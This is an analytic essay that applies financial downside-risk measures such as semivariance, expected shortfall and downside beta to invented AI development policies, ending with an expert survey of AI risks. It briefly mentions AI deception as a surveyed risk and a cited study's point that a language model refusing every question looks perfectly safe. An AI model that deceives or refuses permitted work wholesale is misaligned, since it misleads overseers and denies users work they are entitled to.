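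Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that defining existential risk as the loss of vast amounts of value is undemocratic and relies on assumptions most people do not share, drawn from utilitarianism and transhumanism (the view that favours using technology to go beyond human biology). This objection is serious for a target of 400, because people who reject the target would face Race's 20% chance of extinction along with everyone else. But a target of 100 is not neutral either, since refusing to count missed gains is also a judgment about value.

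Another criticism is that no single threshold is adequate. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, argues that maxipok makes sense if nearly all possible futures fall into two clusters, one nearly worthless and the other extremely good. Its example is a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0% but make every future year 5% less valuable. Maxipok favours the government, even though it lowers expected value. If a future in which humanity survives without the government is worth 1, the expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it.

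The essay splits the effect of any action into two parts. The first is the change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by the average value of the futures that avoid it under the baseline. The second is the new chance of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by the change in that average value. For a switch from Halt to Pace, where catastrophe means extinction, the first part is −0.1 and the second is +75.8. A target of 100, used alone, captures only the first part.

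A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, an online post about the same argument, defended a weaker two-cluster view. The commenter thought most things that could permanently steer civilization away from the best outcomes would leave it less than 10% as good as it might have been. A world stuck at 100 is 25% as good as one at 400, so it would fall into the bad cluster only if the best achievable outcome were above 1,000. The invented policies have outcomes at 0, at 100 to 120, and at 400, and it's hard to see how a single threshold could separate all three groups.

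### The danger that remains after halting

Halt leads at a target of 100 only because the example puts its background risk at 0.9%, just under Pace's 1%. If the background risk were 1.5%, Halt's below-target semivariance would be 150, against 100 for Pace. Once the background risk reaches 1%, Pace stochastically dominates Halt, because its chance of extinction is no higher and its outcome is better whenever humanity survives. Neither a different target nor a larger λ can then put Halt ahead.

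Bostrom reported that people who had studied the question typically put total existential risk at 10–20% for this century, though he warned that such figures rely heavily on subjective judgment. That range includes the risk from AI and outcomes other than extinction, so it can't serve as an estimate of Halt's background risk, but it suggests that the background might be well above 1%. Bostrom thought that natural dangers such as asteroids contribute very little and that most of the risk comes from new technology, including machine intelligence, biotechnology and molecular nanotechnology. Halting AI would not remove the risks from biotechnology and nanotechnology.

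But one can't raise Halt's figure to 1.5% without reconsidering Pace's, because an engineered pandemic that would kill everyone under Halt might also kill everyone under Pace. If slow AI development does nothing about other dangers, Pace's figure is the same 1.5% plus whatever AI adds, and Halt still ranks above Pace at a target of 100. Pace's figure can stay at 1% only if AI removes more danger than it creates, for instance by speeding up vaccine development. If AI adds 0.1 percentage points, it has to remove 0.6 of the original 1.5. Disagreement about Halt and Pace may therefore be about whether AI would make other catastrophes less likely, and have little to do with attitudes to risk.

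### Fixing a share of the worst cases

Banks and insurers often set the threshold by probability, as with *value at risk*. In finance, value at risk is a loss, but on the outcome scale the 5% value at risk is the level that a policy falls short of in no more than 5% of cases. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, gives 95% and 99% as example confidence levels, which correspond to the worst 5% and the worst 1% of cases.

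At 5%, value at risk is 100 for Halt, 120 for Pace and 0 for Race. Limit's chance of catastrophe is exactly 5%, so its value at risk depends on how the cutoff is defined. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) distinguishes a lower and an upper version, which are 0 and 120 for Limit, and uses the upper one for value at risk. This makes Limit look as safe as Pace, but if Limit's chance of catastrophe rises to 5.1%, its value at risk drops from 120 to 0. Value at risk also doesn't measure how bad the cases beyond the cutoff are, so it would not distinguish a 4% chance of a recession from a 4% chance of extinction.

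*Expected shortfall* is the average outcome within the worst cases. Finance usually reverses the sign, so that a larger number means a larger loss, but here a higher score is safer. For the worst share α (alpha), let q be the outcome at which the probabilities, added up from the bottom, first reach α. Then

expected shortfall = [E(X; X < q) + q × (α − P(X < q))] / α

The first term adds up the outcomes below q, each multiplied by its probability. The second adds enough of the outcome q to fill the rest of the tail. For the worst 1% of Halt, extinction takes up 0.9 percentage points and today's world the remaining 0.1, so the average is 0.1 × 100 / 1, or 10.

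Acerbi and Tasche show why splitting an outcome this way matters. A simpler formula averages all outcomes at or below q. For Halt, q is 100, so this formula averages the entire distribution and gives 99.1 instead of 10. If Halt's background risk rose from 0.9% to 1%, the simpler formula's result would fall from 99.1 to 0, while expected shortfall would fall from 10 to 0. Acerbi and Tasche also prove that expected shortfall never jumps when α changes slightly.

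| Worst share | Halt | Pace | Limit | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 82 | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 96.4 | 115.2 | 96 | 80 |
| 50% | 98.2 | 117.6 | 108 | 240 |
| 100% | 99.1 | 174.8 | 114 | 320 |

When α is below 0.9%, all four policies score 0 because their tails contain only catastrophe. Halt then ranks first until α reaches 1.5%, Pace ranks first from there to about 28%, and Race ranks first above that. Of the two conventional choices for α, 1% favors Halt and 5% favors Pace, so someone who adopts one of them out of habit has also chosen between those policies.

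### Why a 5% risk and a 20% risk can score the same

The average outcome in the worst 5% of cases is 0 for both Limit and Race, although Race is four times as likely to end in extinction. Every case in that tail is already extinction, so making extinction more likely cannot lower the average. A regulator who relied on this score would give a company no credit for cutting the risk from 20% to 6%. Below-target semivariance avoids this problem because it keeps rising with the chance of extinction.

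*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent definition that makes the ties easier to understand. One shifts as much probability as possible toward the worst outcomes, without multiplying any outcome's probability by more than 1/α, and then takes the ordinary mean. For the worst 5%, the limit is a factor of 20. Pace's 1% chance of catastrophe becomes 20%, so its score is 0.8 × 120, or 96. Limit's 5% chance becomes 100%, and Race's 20% chance reaches 100% at a factor of only 5, so Limit and Race both score 0.

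This gives a possible reason for choosing a particular percentage. Somebody who suspects that the estimated chance of catastrophe is too low by a factor of up to 20 could use the worst 5%, and somebody who suspects a factor of up to 2 could use the worst 50%. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two motives for focusing on bad scenarios. People may be unable to assign sharp probabilities and so act as if the probabilities were unfavourable, or they may think worse scenarios deserve more attention even when they can assign probabilities. The factor of 20 fits the first motive well for a 1% estimate, but it makes little sense for Race's 20%, which could be too low by a factor of 5 at most.

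Researchers already use expected shortfall on AI systems, though mostly to judge how well a system performs its tasks. Perrier proposes it for chains of work partly automated by AI, such as demand forecasting, warehouse picking and delivery. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, use it to limit the harm from a language model's worst answers, such as toxic comments. A tail percentage is easier to interpret in these settings than in AI development policy. A model that answers a million questions has an actual worst 5% of answers, but the AI transition happens only once, so its worst 5% refers to the probabilities someone assigns to possible outcomes.

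Chen and colleagues also face a version of the problem with Halt. They give a refusal to answer a harm score of 0, so a model that refuses every question meets any limit on risk. They say developers should avoid this and aim for a risk close to the limit, since extra caution has drawbacks. Refusing looks perfectly safe because they score it 0, just as Halt's ranking depends on the background risk and on whether today's world meets the target.

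### What coherence requires

Since measures can disagree this much, it would be useful to rule some out in advance. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a risk measure should have, and called measures with all four coherent.

- **Monotonicity:** if one policy does at least as well as another in every circumstance, it must not count as riskier. Improving Pace's best outcome, for example, must not make Pace look more dangerous, as it does with variance and below-mean semivariance.
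- **Translation invariance:** if every outcome improves by 10 points, measured risk must fall by 10 points. In finance, one can picture this as adding cash to a portfolio until its risk is acceptable. Nobody can add 10 points to an extinct world, so the condition has little practical meaning for the outcome that matters most.
- **Positive homogeneity:** doubling every outcome must double the measured risk. A change of units, such as putting today's world at 1,000 instead of 100, then cannot alter the order of the policies. Someone who thinks that doubling the stakes more than doubles the danger would reject this property.
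- **Subadditivity:** the risk of two ventures together must not exceed the sum of their separate risks.

Value at risk fails the last of these, subadditivity. Suppose that two laboratories each run a project with an independent 4% chance of causing extinction, and that the world otherwise stays at 100. Each project passes a 5% value-at-risk test when a regulator tests it alone, but together they carry a 7.8% chance of extinction and fail. The example only loosely fits subadditivity, which concerns losses that add up, because humanity can go extinct only once. Testing each laboratory separately is still dangerous. Under expected shortfall at 5%, each project would score only 20 out of 100 even when tested alone.

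Acerbi and Tasche prove that expected shortfall has all four properties, even when outcomes are discrete, as they are here. Below-target semivariance fails some of them, including translation invariance, but when one policy dominates another, it never ranks the dominant policy as riskier. Coherence is therefore not the only reasonable standard, and it doesn't determine which tail percentage to use. Expected shortfall is coherent at 1%, 5% and 50%, but it ranks Halt first at 1%, Pace first at 5% and Race first at 50%.

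Averaging the scores for several tail shares can break some ties, and the average is also a coherent measure. Averaging the 5% and 25% scores gives Pace 105.6, Halt 89.2, Limit 48 and Race 40. Limit and Race now differ, but the planner has to justify two percentages and their weights instead of just one.

### Who could justify a line

The case for setting the target at today's welfare, 100, is that people know what it is like and most would regard a permanent fall below it as a loss. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists the wish to leave future generations an intact environment among the motives for precaution. A target of 100 extends that idea to welfare as a whole, since a generation fails to meet it by passing on less than it received. But 100 is the value of the world overall, and a person dying of a disease that AI might help to cure has little reason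 to treat today's world as good enough.

A minimum acceptable level could be lower, for instance the level at which everyone has food, safety and some political freedom. The philosopher John Rawls argued that people who did not know their own place in society would choose the arrangement with the best worst position, a rule called maximin. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence*, a critique of that argument, lists among its psychological assumptions that the chooser cares very little about gains above the minimum. Someone who cares that little can use a downside measure alone and accept Halt, while someone who does care about those gains can use the minimum as the target in the full score.

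Maximin itself is no help in choosing among these policies, because the worst outcome of each one is extinction. Bostrom similarly objects that, since nobody can reduce the risk of extinction to zero, maximin would mean choosing whatever is best on the assumption that extinction is coming. On that assumption, people might as well enjoy the time they have left.

A target set at achievable potential doesn't treat the present as a natural stopping point. Forethought's *Better Futures* separates the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century from the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it, and argues that there may be more room to improve the second. That is a good reason to count large gains somewhere in the analysis, but a weaker reason to count them in the risk measure, where a high target makes a policy with a 20% chance of extinction look like the cautious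 choice. Including them in the mean counts their value without treating today's world as a disaster.

It also matters who chooses the target. An AI company that expects to profit from a race has an interest in a target of 400, but it would be setting that target for billions of people who share the danger and not the profits. A government could more easily defend a target of 100 to those people, though it would also have to explain the lost benefits to those who would have received them.

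A planner who can't decide where to set the threshold could check the range of thresholds over which a policy stays safest. Pace is the safest of the four policies for every target between about 103 and 235, and for every tail share between 1.5% and 28%. Those ranges depend heavily on Race having a 20% chance of catastrophe. If that chance were 2%, Race would look safest at any target above about 135, and for the worst 5% of cases it would score 240, against 96 for Pace.

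## Downside beta: does a policy help or hurt when things go badly?

Halt, Limit, Pace and Race each determine how the whole world develops AI. Most real decisions are much smaller. For example, a government might fund AI safety research or stockpile vaccines while the rest of the world carries on roughly as before. The value of such a measure depends partly on when it helps. Most buyers of fire insurance pay more than they ever get back, but they buy it because it pays out when they have lost their house. In finance, beta measures this property, and downside beta measures it using only bad times.

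### Ordinary beta

Ordinary beta shows how much an asset's return tends to move when the whole market moves. If X is the asset's return and M is the market's, then

ordinary beta = cov(X, M) / var(M)

The covariance, cov(X, M), is the average of (X − its mean) × (M − its mean). It is positive if the asset tends to do well when the market does, and negative if it tends to do well when the market does badly. Beta is this covariance divided by the market's variance, so the market itself has a beta of 1. A share with a beta of 1.5 tends to lose about 15% when the market loses 10%.

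The capital asset pricing model (CAPM) is the standard theory of how risk affects share prices. It measures a share's risk by beta instead of variance, because bad luck at single companies mostly averages out for someone who owns many shares, but a fall in the whole market does not. According to the CAPM, an asset's expected return above the risk-free rate (the return on a safe asset such as a short-term government bond) is proportional to its beta. Investors should accept low returns from assets with negative betas because they work as insurance.

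To apply this to AI policy, let X be the number of points a policy adds on the outcome scale. The benchmark M, which replaces the market, is how well the world fares under default AI development, meaning without the policy.

### Two downside betas

In their work on American shares, Ang and colleagues used a downside beta that takes both the covariance and the variance only over periods when the market is below its mean, μ:

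centred downside beta = cov(X, M | M < μ) / var(M | M < μ)

The vertical bar means "given that". They credit this formula to Bawa and Lindenberg (1977), in *Capital Market Equilibrium in a Mean-Lower Partial Moment Framework*, who derived a version of the CAPM for investors who care about the mean and about shortfalls from a threshold. But the formula that Galagedera, in *Relationship between downside beta and CAPM beta*, attributes to the same article is different:

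fixed-threshold downside beta = E[X × min(M − T, 0)] / E[min(M − T, 0)²]

Here T is the risk-free rate, X is the asset's return above that rate, and the denominator is the benchmark's below-target semivariance. For a policy measure, the natural counterpart of the risk-free asset is doing nothing, so X is the measure's effect, and the analyst has to choose T.

The centred form measures how the asset's returns change as a bad market gets worse. It is negative if the returns improve, even if the asset loses money throughout. The fixed-threshold form depends on whether the asset gains or loses in bad times, with the most weight on the worst of them.

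### Three small measures

Suppose default AI development can lead to a good, middling or bad state of the world, and a government is considering three measures. The numbers are invented.

| State | Chance | Benchmark | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 60% | 200 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Middling | 20% | 100 | 5 | 0 | −10 |
| Bad | 20% | 20 | 25 | 20 | −10 |

A could be a stockpile of food and medicine, which is useless in good times. B could be a program of automated medical research that makes a prosperous world healthier and also helps contain an engineered pandemic. C could be a cut to disaster relief, which goes unnoticed until a disaster happens. The bad state has a value of 20, which means that people survive but the world is far worse off than today.

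The benchmark has a mean of 144 and a variance of 5,344. A adds nothing in the good state, so only the middling and bad states contribute to its covariance with the benchmark. That covariance is 0.2 × 5 × (100 − 144) + 0.2 × 25 × (20 − 144) = −664, and dividing it by 5,344 gives an ordinary beta of −0.12. The other figures follow, with the fixed threshold at the benchmark's mean.

| Measure | Mean effect | Ordinary beta | Centred downside beta | Fixed-threshold downside beta |
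|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | −0.12 | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| B | 28 | +0.16 | −0.25 | −0.14 |
| C | −4 | +0.06 | 0 | +0.10 |

B makes no state worse, and it adds 20 points in the bad state, when they matter most. Its ordinary beta is positive only because it adds even more in the good state. By that measure, B is the riskiest of the three, riskier even than the cut to disaster relief. Both downside betas correct this mistake and show B as insurance.

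The centred form makes a different mistake by giving C a downside beta of 0. C takes away 10 points in both the middling and the bad state, so its effect does not vary between them and the covariance is zero. In this example, a planner who checked C's mean effect of −4 would see that it does harm on average. But if C also added 10 points in the good state, its mean effect would be +2 and its centred downside beta would still be 0, so a planner could not tell from either number that it hurts people in bad times. A policy that took away 10 points in the middling state and 5 in the bad state would even get a centred downside beta of −0.06, as if it were insurance, while the fixed-threshold form gives +0.06.

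There is a second reason to prefer the fixed-threshold form for policy. Suppose the government adopts only a small fraction ε (epsilon) of a measure, so that outcomes become M + εX. Expanding the square gives

min(M + εX − T, 0)² ≈ min(M − T, 0)² + 2εX × min(M − T, 0)

Adopting a small fraction ε of a policy changes the below-target semivariance by a proportion of about 2ε times the policy's fixed-threshold downside beta. Adopting a tenth of A lowers the semivariance by about 2 × 0.1 × 0.19, or 3.8%. The approximation is still fairly good for the whole of A, where it gives a fall of 38% and the actual fall is 35%. Fixed-threshold downside beta therefore shows how much a small policy change adds to or removes from the world's downside risk, as ordinary beta does for variance.

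B can still be the better policy. Adopting B raises the mean by 28 points, while A raises it by 6, but B leaves a below-target semivariance of 2,550, compared with A's 2,264. With the score used earlier, mean − λ × below-target semivariance, and a target of 144, B beats A unless λ exceeds about 0.077.

Finance has other versions of downside beta, and some would be poor guides here. Galagedera describes a 1989 version by Harlow and Rao that measures X as a deviation from its own mean. That would change B's figure from −0.14 to +0.13. B's large gain in the good state raises its mean effect to 28, so its 20 points of help in the bad state would count as a shortfall of 8. Below-mean semivariance had the same defect. Estrada proposed a version in 2002 that counts only cases where the asset and the market are both below their means. Its numerator is an average of products of two numbers that are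 never positive, so the result can never be negative and no policy measure could qualify as insurance.

Galagedera also proves that Harlow and Rao's downside beta equals ordinary beta if an asset's return has a straight-line relationship with the market's, apart from random noise. Downside beta adds information only when the relationship is not a straight line. B's effects fall from 40 to 0 and then rise to 20 as the world gets worse, which is why its betas differ so much.

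### The evidence from share prices

If investors dislike losing money in falling markets more than they like making it in rising ones, they should demand extra return from shares with high downside betas. Ang and colleagues looked for this premium in shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange between July 1963 and December 2001. They calculated each share's downside beta from a year of daily returns, sorted the shares into five groups, and compared the groups' average returns over the same year.

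The fifth of shares with the lowest downside betas returned 2.7% a year more than the risk-free rate, and the fifth with the highest returned 14.5% more. Some of that gap arises because shares with high downside betas usually have high ordinary betas too. Sorting by the difference between the two betas shrank the gap to 6.6 percentage points. After allowing for company size, recent returns and other characteristics, the estimated premium was about 6% a year for each extra point of downside beta. The choice of cutoff hardly mattered, since downside betas measured when the market's return was below its mean, below the risk-free rate and below zero had correlations with one another of more than 0.96.

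That last result doesn't carry over to AI policy. On a typical day, the market's mean return, the risk-free rate and zero are almost equal, but the plausible thresholds on the outcome scale are far apart. If the threshold in the three-measure example moves from 144 to 100, only the bad state lies below it. The fixed-threshold form then gives −0.31 for A, −0.25 for B and +0.13 for C. The centred form is undefined, because the benchmark has no variance within a single state and the formula would divide by zero.

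The main objection to the 2006 result is that Ang and colleagues measured betas and returns over the same year, so no investor could have known those betas in advance. Levi and Welch (2018), in *Market-Beta and Downside Risk*, illustrate the problem with company takeovers. Shares in companies that receive a takeover bid typically gain 20% to 30%, but nobody concludes that investors demanded a high return for the risk of being bought out, because the gain was a surprise. Levi and Welch found the same problem with ordinary beta. Each extra point of beta went with 8.4% more return a year when they used betas from the same year as the returns, but with betas from the year before, the figure was −0.3% and not statistically significant.

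The premium for downside beta also disappeared or became negative once they used only past data. Their evidence suggests that even an investor who cares only about falling markets would do better to look at ordinary beta. When they predicted each share's downside beta from the previous year's figures, an extra point of past ordinary beta went with 0.64 points more downside beta, compared with 0.39 for an extra point of past downside beta. When they used both, past downside beta added almost nothing.

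Part of the reason is a shortage of data. A year has about 250 trading days, and the market falls on fewer than half of them, so an estimate of downside beta uses less than half of the year's data. The market's returns on those days also cover a narrower range, which makes the slope of the fitted line harder to estimate. And the gap between a share's upside and downside betas is mostly noise. A gap of 0.5 in one year predicted a gap of only about 0.05 in the next.

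Ordinary beta did well at identifying which shares would lose more when the market fell, which is what downside beta was meant to do. On days when the market lost at least 1.4%, its average loss was 2.4%. Shares with past ordinary betas below 0.5 lost about 0.8% on those days, and shares with betas above 1 lost 3.1%.

Other researchers have mostly agreed that the premium is fragile. Atilgan, Demirtas and Gunaydin (*Downside beta and the cross section of equity returns*, 2020) reproduced a positive relation between downside beta and later returns when they weighted all New York exchange shares equally. The relation vanished when they weighted shares by company size, controlled for other influences on returns, or added more years and exchanges. Atilgan, Bali and colleagues (*Global downside risk and equity returns*, 2019) found a mostly negative relation in 26 developed markets. But Post, van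 Vliet and Lansdorp (*Sorting out Downside Beta*, 2009) reported that downside beta, if properly defined and estimated, separated high-return from low-return American shares much better than ordinary beta did.

The newest work, *Realized semibetas* (Bollerslev, Patton and Quaedvlieg, 2021), splits beta into four parts, depending on whether the market rose or fell and whether the share rose or fell. Two of the parts cover falling markets. One measures how much the share falls with the market, and the other measures how much it rises when the market falls. Downside beta subtracts the second from the first, so a share that sometimes falls sharply and sometimes rises sharply when the market falls can look the same as one that barely moves.

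The researchers used prices taken every 15 minutes for large American companies from 1993 to 2019. They estimated that investors earned 18.1% a year more for each extra point of the part of beta that measures falling with the market, and gave up 7.8% a year for each extra point of the part that measures rising when the market falls. In a market without frictions, the two figures should be equal in size, because anyone could sell short a share that falls with the market and gain when it falls. Selling short means borrowing a share, selling it and buying it back later. The researchers attribute the difference to rules and risks that keep many investors from doing this. The two parts of beta that concern rising markets earned no significant premium.

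*A Cross-Sectional Decomposition of Firms' Market Betas* (Doshi and Jacobs, 2026) splits beta by company instead of by day. A share's beta is a weighted sum of its covariances with every share in the market, and the paper separates the negative covariances from the positive ones. Only the negative part earned a premium in data from 1962 to 2023. The tenth of shares that offered the most protection through negative covariances returned about 5.2% a year less than the tenth that offered the least, and a premium remained after controlling for downside beta and semibetas.

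So the premium for downside beta, as Ang and colleagues measured it, has not held up well, though investors seem to accept lower returns for some kinds of protection. For AI policy, the premium's weakness matters less than why downside beta was so hard to estimate. A planner can value protection in bad times whether or not shareholders paid for it between 1963 and 2001. But even with tens of millions of daily returns, researchers could barely distinguish a share's behaviour in bad times from its behaviour in general, and AI policies have no such record. Share prices react to news about AI, but they can't show how a policy would perform in a future without a stock market.

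However, Levi and Welch's advice to use ordinary beta doesn't automatically apply to policy. It works for shares because most shares behave in much the same way in rising and falling markets, so the extra data from good days reduces the noise. A vaccine stockpile is different because it is meant to work only in bad times. Anyone estimating its beta would have to guess what it does in each scenario, and including the scenarios in which it does nothing wouldn't make the other guesses more reliable.

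The four-way split is also useful for policy, even without a market premium. Suppose a policy measure's effect stands in for the share's return, and the benchmark's distance from 144 stands in for the market's. B's ordinary beta of +0.16 is then the sum of +0.25 from helping in good times and −0.09 from helping in bad times. A's −0.12 comes entirely from helping in bad times, and C's +0.06 entirely from doing harm in them. A planner who sees the split can tell that B helps in both good and bad times, even though its positive beta could make it look dangerous.

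### The climate beta

The closest worked precedent for a policy beta comes from climate economics. In *The climate beta*, Dietz, Gollier and Kessler (2018) asked whether cutting greenhouse gas emissions reduces or adds to the risks that future generations face. Their beta is an elasticity, meaning the percentage by which the benefit of cutting emissions changes when world consumption is 1% higher. It covers both good and bad futures, so it resembles ordinary beta more than downside beta.

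Economists use such a beta to choose a discount rate, which determines how much a future benefit is worth today:

discount rate = risk-free rate + beta × risk premium

Dietz and colleagues use a risk-free rate of 1.6% and a risk premium of 4.8 percentage points, based on about 150 years of American market data. A benefit of $1,000 expected in 100 years is then worth about $204 today if its beta is 0, but only about $2 if its beta is 1.

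Dietz and colleagues found that the beta of climate policy is close to 1 for benefits that arrive within about a century, although many people think of climate policy as insurance, which suggests a negative beta. They used DICE, a model by the economist William Nordhaus that links economic growth, emissions, temperature and climate damage. They ran it 50,000 times with different values for ten uncertain quantities, including productivity growth and how much warming a given rise in carbon dioxide causes. In each run they removed one gigatonne of carbon dioxide and recorded how much the world gained.

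Productivity growth affected beta most. If productivity grows quickly, people are richer and burn more fuel, the planet warms more, and each tonne of avoided emissions prevents more damage. The model also assumes that a given amount of warming destroys roughly a fixed share of output, so a richer world has more to lose. Cutting emissions therefore brings the largest benefits in futures that are already rich. When only temporary shocks to productivity were uncertain, beta was 1.06 for benefits arriving in 2115. When all ten quantities were uncertain, it was 0.85 in 2115, and it fell to 0.49 by 2215 if governments did little to cut emissions.

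Beta becomes negative if the main uncertainty is how strongly the climate responds to emissions, or how much harm warming does. Suppose growth is known and climate damage reduces output by about 5%. If warming turns out to be 1% more harmful than expected, the benefit of cutting emissions rises by 1% and consumption falls by only about 0.05%. Dividing one by the other gives a beta of about −19. Dietz and colleagues use this to explain why earlier studies disagreed. In 2007, Sandsmark and Vennemo found a negative beta with a model in which only the harm from warming was uncertain. In 2011, Nordhaus allowed growth to vary and found that the hottest futures tended to be rich.

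The $204 and $2 above assume the same expected benefit in both cases, but a benefit that rises with consumption will on average be larger in a growing economy. A high beta therefore does not make climate policy a bad investment. Dietz and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, a project's value today rises with beta whenever beta is above γ − g/σ², where γ (gamma) is how strongly people dislike risk, g is the average growth rate of consumption and σ (sigma) is its volatility. With γ at 2, growth of 2% and volatility of 4%, that threshold is 2 − 0.02/0.04², or −10.5. The climate beta is far above it, so overall a higher beta makes cutting emissions more valuable. B has an advantage over A at low values of λ for a similar reason, because B adds most in the state that is both the most likely and the best.

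### AI safety spending

As in the climate case, the sign of the beta for AI safety spending would depend on the main source of uncertainty. Suppose that is how powerful AI becomes. If AI becomes very powerful, the world will be rich and accidents will do more damage, so safety work will prevent more harm. If AI turns out to be weak, the world will be poorer and safety work will prevent little harm. The bad state in the benchmark might then be a war or a depression unrelated to AI. A safety program might add 20 points in the good state, 5 in the middling state and 0 in the bad one. Its ordinary beta would be +0.12 and its fixed-threshold downside beta about −0.01, so it would provide almost no insurance.

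Now suppose that everyone knows how powerful AI will become, and the main uncertainty is how hard it is to align, meaning to make it pursue the goals people intend. The world then does badly because alignment is hard, which is when safety work is most useful. The effects of safety work would resemble A's, and both its ordinary and downside betas would be negative. The difficulty of alignment plays the same role here as the climate's response to emissions.

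Which picture is right depends on what makes the future uncertain. In DICE, ordinary swings in productivity outweighed uncertainty about climate, even though Dietz and colleagues allowed for catastrophic damage. Someone who thinks default AI development resembles Race should expect catastrophic risk to outweigh ordinary economic uncertainty, since all the variation in Race's outcomes comes from whether AI kills everyone. On that view, safety spending is much more likely than emissions cuts to act as insurance.

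Safety work may also be of little use in the very worst futures. If alignment is extremely hard, a modest research program might fail completely, while the same program could decide the outcome if alignment is only fairly hard. Suppose the program adds 0 in the good state, 25 in the middling state and 5 in the bad one. The fixed-threshold form gives −0.10, which is sensible for a program that helps only when the world is doing worse than average. The centred form gives +0.25, as if the program were dangerous, because it helps less in the bad state than in the middling one.

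### Policies that change the benchmark

Beta assumes that the addition is too small to change the benchmark much. Dietz and colleagues satisfied this condition by removing one gigatonne of carbon dioxide from an atmosphere that held about 3,167. In their results, if governments cut emissions deeply enough to aim for no more than 2°C of warming, the climate beta stays between 0.9 and 1 after 2100 instead of falling to about 0.5. With less warming, uncertainty about its effects matters less. The beta of cutting one more tonne therefore depends on how much governments have already decided to cut.

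The problem is much worse for a policy that decides whether humanity survives. Suppose default development is Race and a government can replace it with Pace. The "addition" is then the outcome under Pace minus the outcome under Race in each possible case, so it depends on which Pace outcomes are paired with which Race outcomes. The ordinary beta of the switch is −0.81 if Pace does best in the cases where Race would also have gone well, and −1.70 if Pace does best in exactly the cases where Race would have ended in extinction. The probability of each outcome under Pace is the same for both pairings.

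Downside beta does no better. With the threshold at 100, the fixed-threshold form gives −1.14 under the first pairing and −4 under the second. Under the rule for small measures, which doubles these figures, below-target semivariance should fall by 228% or 800%. But semivariance can't go below zero, so it can't fall by more than 100%. It actually falls by 95% under both pairings, from 2,000 to 100. The centred form is undefined because extinction is the only outcome below Race's mean. An elasticity like the climate beta also fails, because a percentage change from zero consumption is undefined.

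A planner choosing between Pace and Race should therefore compare their full distributions of outcomes, and use beta only afterwards, for smaller measures within the chosen policy. Even a measure that rarely makes a difference can be too large for beta if its effect is large when it does. Suppose a grant for safety research lowers Race's chance of extinction from 20% to 19.9%. It does nothing in 99.9% of cases, but in the remaining 0.1% it turns a 0 into a 400. Its fixed-threshold downside beta, with the threshold at 100, is −0.02, which suggests a 4% fall in below-target semivariance. The actual fall is from 2,000 to 1,990, or 0.5%. The beta estimate is eight times too high because it treats all 400 points as reducing the shortfall, although the shortfall is only 100. For a grant like this, the change in the chance of extinction is easier to calculate and more accurate than any beta.

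## Estimating the lower tail without a record of catastrophes

Downside measures depend most on the probabilities that people know least about. Suppose an analyst puts Pace's chance of extinction at 1% when it is really 2%, and wrongly assigns the other percentage point to the outcome of 120. Correcting the error lowers the mean by less than 1%, from 174.8 to 173.6. But the below-target semivariance doubles from 100 to 200, and the expected shortfall for the worst 5% of cases drops from 96 to 72. An error of the same size about the best outcome, such as a 21% chance of 400 instead of 20%, would change the mean by 2.8 and leave both downside measures unchanged.

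### How many trials a comparison would need

If someone could run the AI transition many times, they could count the catastrophes under each policy. A standard formula gives the number of runs needed to tell two probabilities, p₁ and p₂, apart:

trials of each policy = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the two policies are equally dangerous, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For Halt's 0.9% and Pace's 1%, the term in square brackets is 0.008919 + 0.0099 = 0.018819. Dividing by 0.001² gives 18,819, and multiplying by about 7.85 gives roughly 148,000 independent trials of each policy.

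Bigger differences are much easier to detect. Telling Limit's 5% from Pace's 1% would take about 280 trials of each policy, and telling Race's 20% from Pace's 1% would take about 37 of each, but there have been no trials of any of these policies.

A planner who only minimizes below-target semivariance prefers Halt (90) to Pace (100) because of a difference that no feasible evidence could confirm. A planner who uses the full score with λ at 1 has more room for error, because Pace's higher mean keeps it ahead of Halt until Pace's chance of extinction reaches about 1.65%. Distinguishing 1.65% from 0.9% would still take about 3,500 trials of each policy.

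Surviving a policy once is weak evidence that it is safe. Someone who initially thought a policy was equally likely to carry a 1% or a 20% risk of catastrophe would, after the world survived it once, put the odds at about 55 to 45 in favour of the lower figure. A catastrophe would be stronger evidence for the higher figure, but nobody could use that evidence if the catastrophe caused human extinction.

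Waiting for catastrophes in order to estimate their rate is also slow. For catastrophes that happen at a steady rate, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) gives the variance of the estimated yearly rate as the rate divided by the number of years observed. If the rate is 1% a year, the standard error after a century is 1 percentage point, as large as the rate itself. Reducing the error to a tenth of a point would take 10,000 years of observation.

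### Asking experts

The obvious substitute for a record is the judgement of people who study the danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, which researchers at MIT, the University of Queensland and elsewhere ran between September and November 2025. The experts answered anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and could revise their own over three rounds. The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, but each expert rated only those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

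For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that AI might cause over the next five years. The experts did this twice, first assuming that organizations and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and then assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The table gives the averages for the five risks with the highest mean severity, on a scale from 1 to 5.

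| Risk | Mean severity without new measures | Chance of catastrophic harm without new measures | Chance with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Races between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

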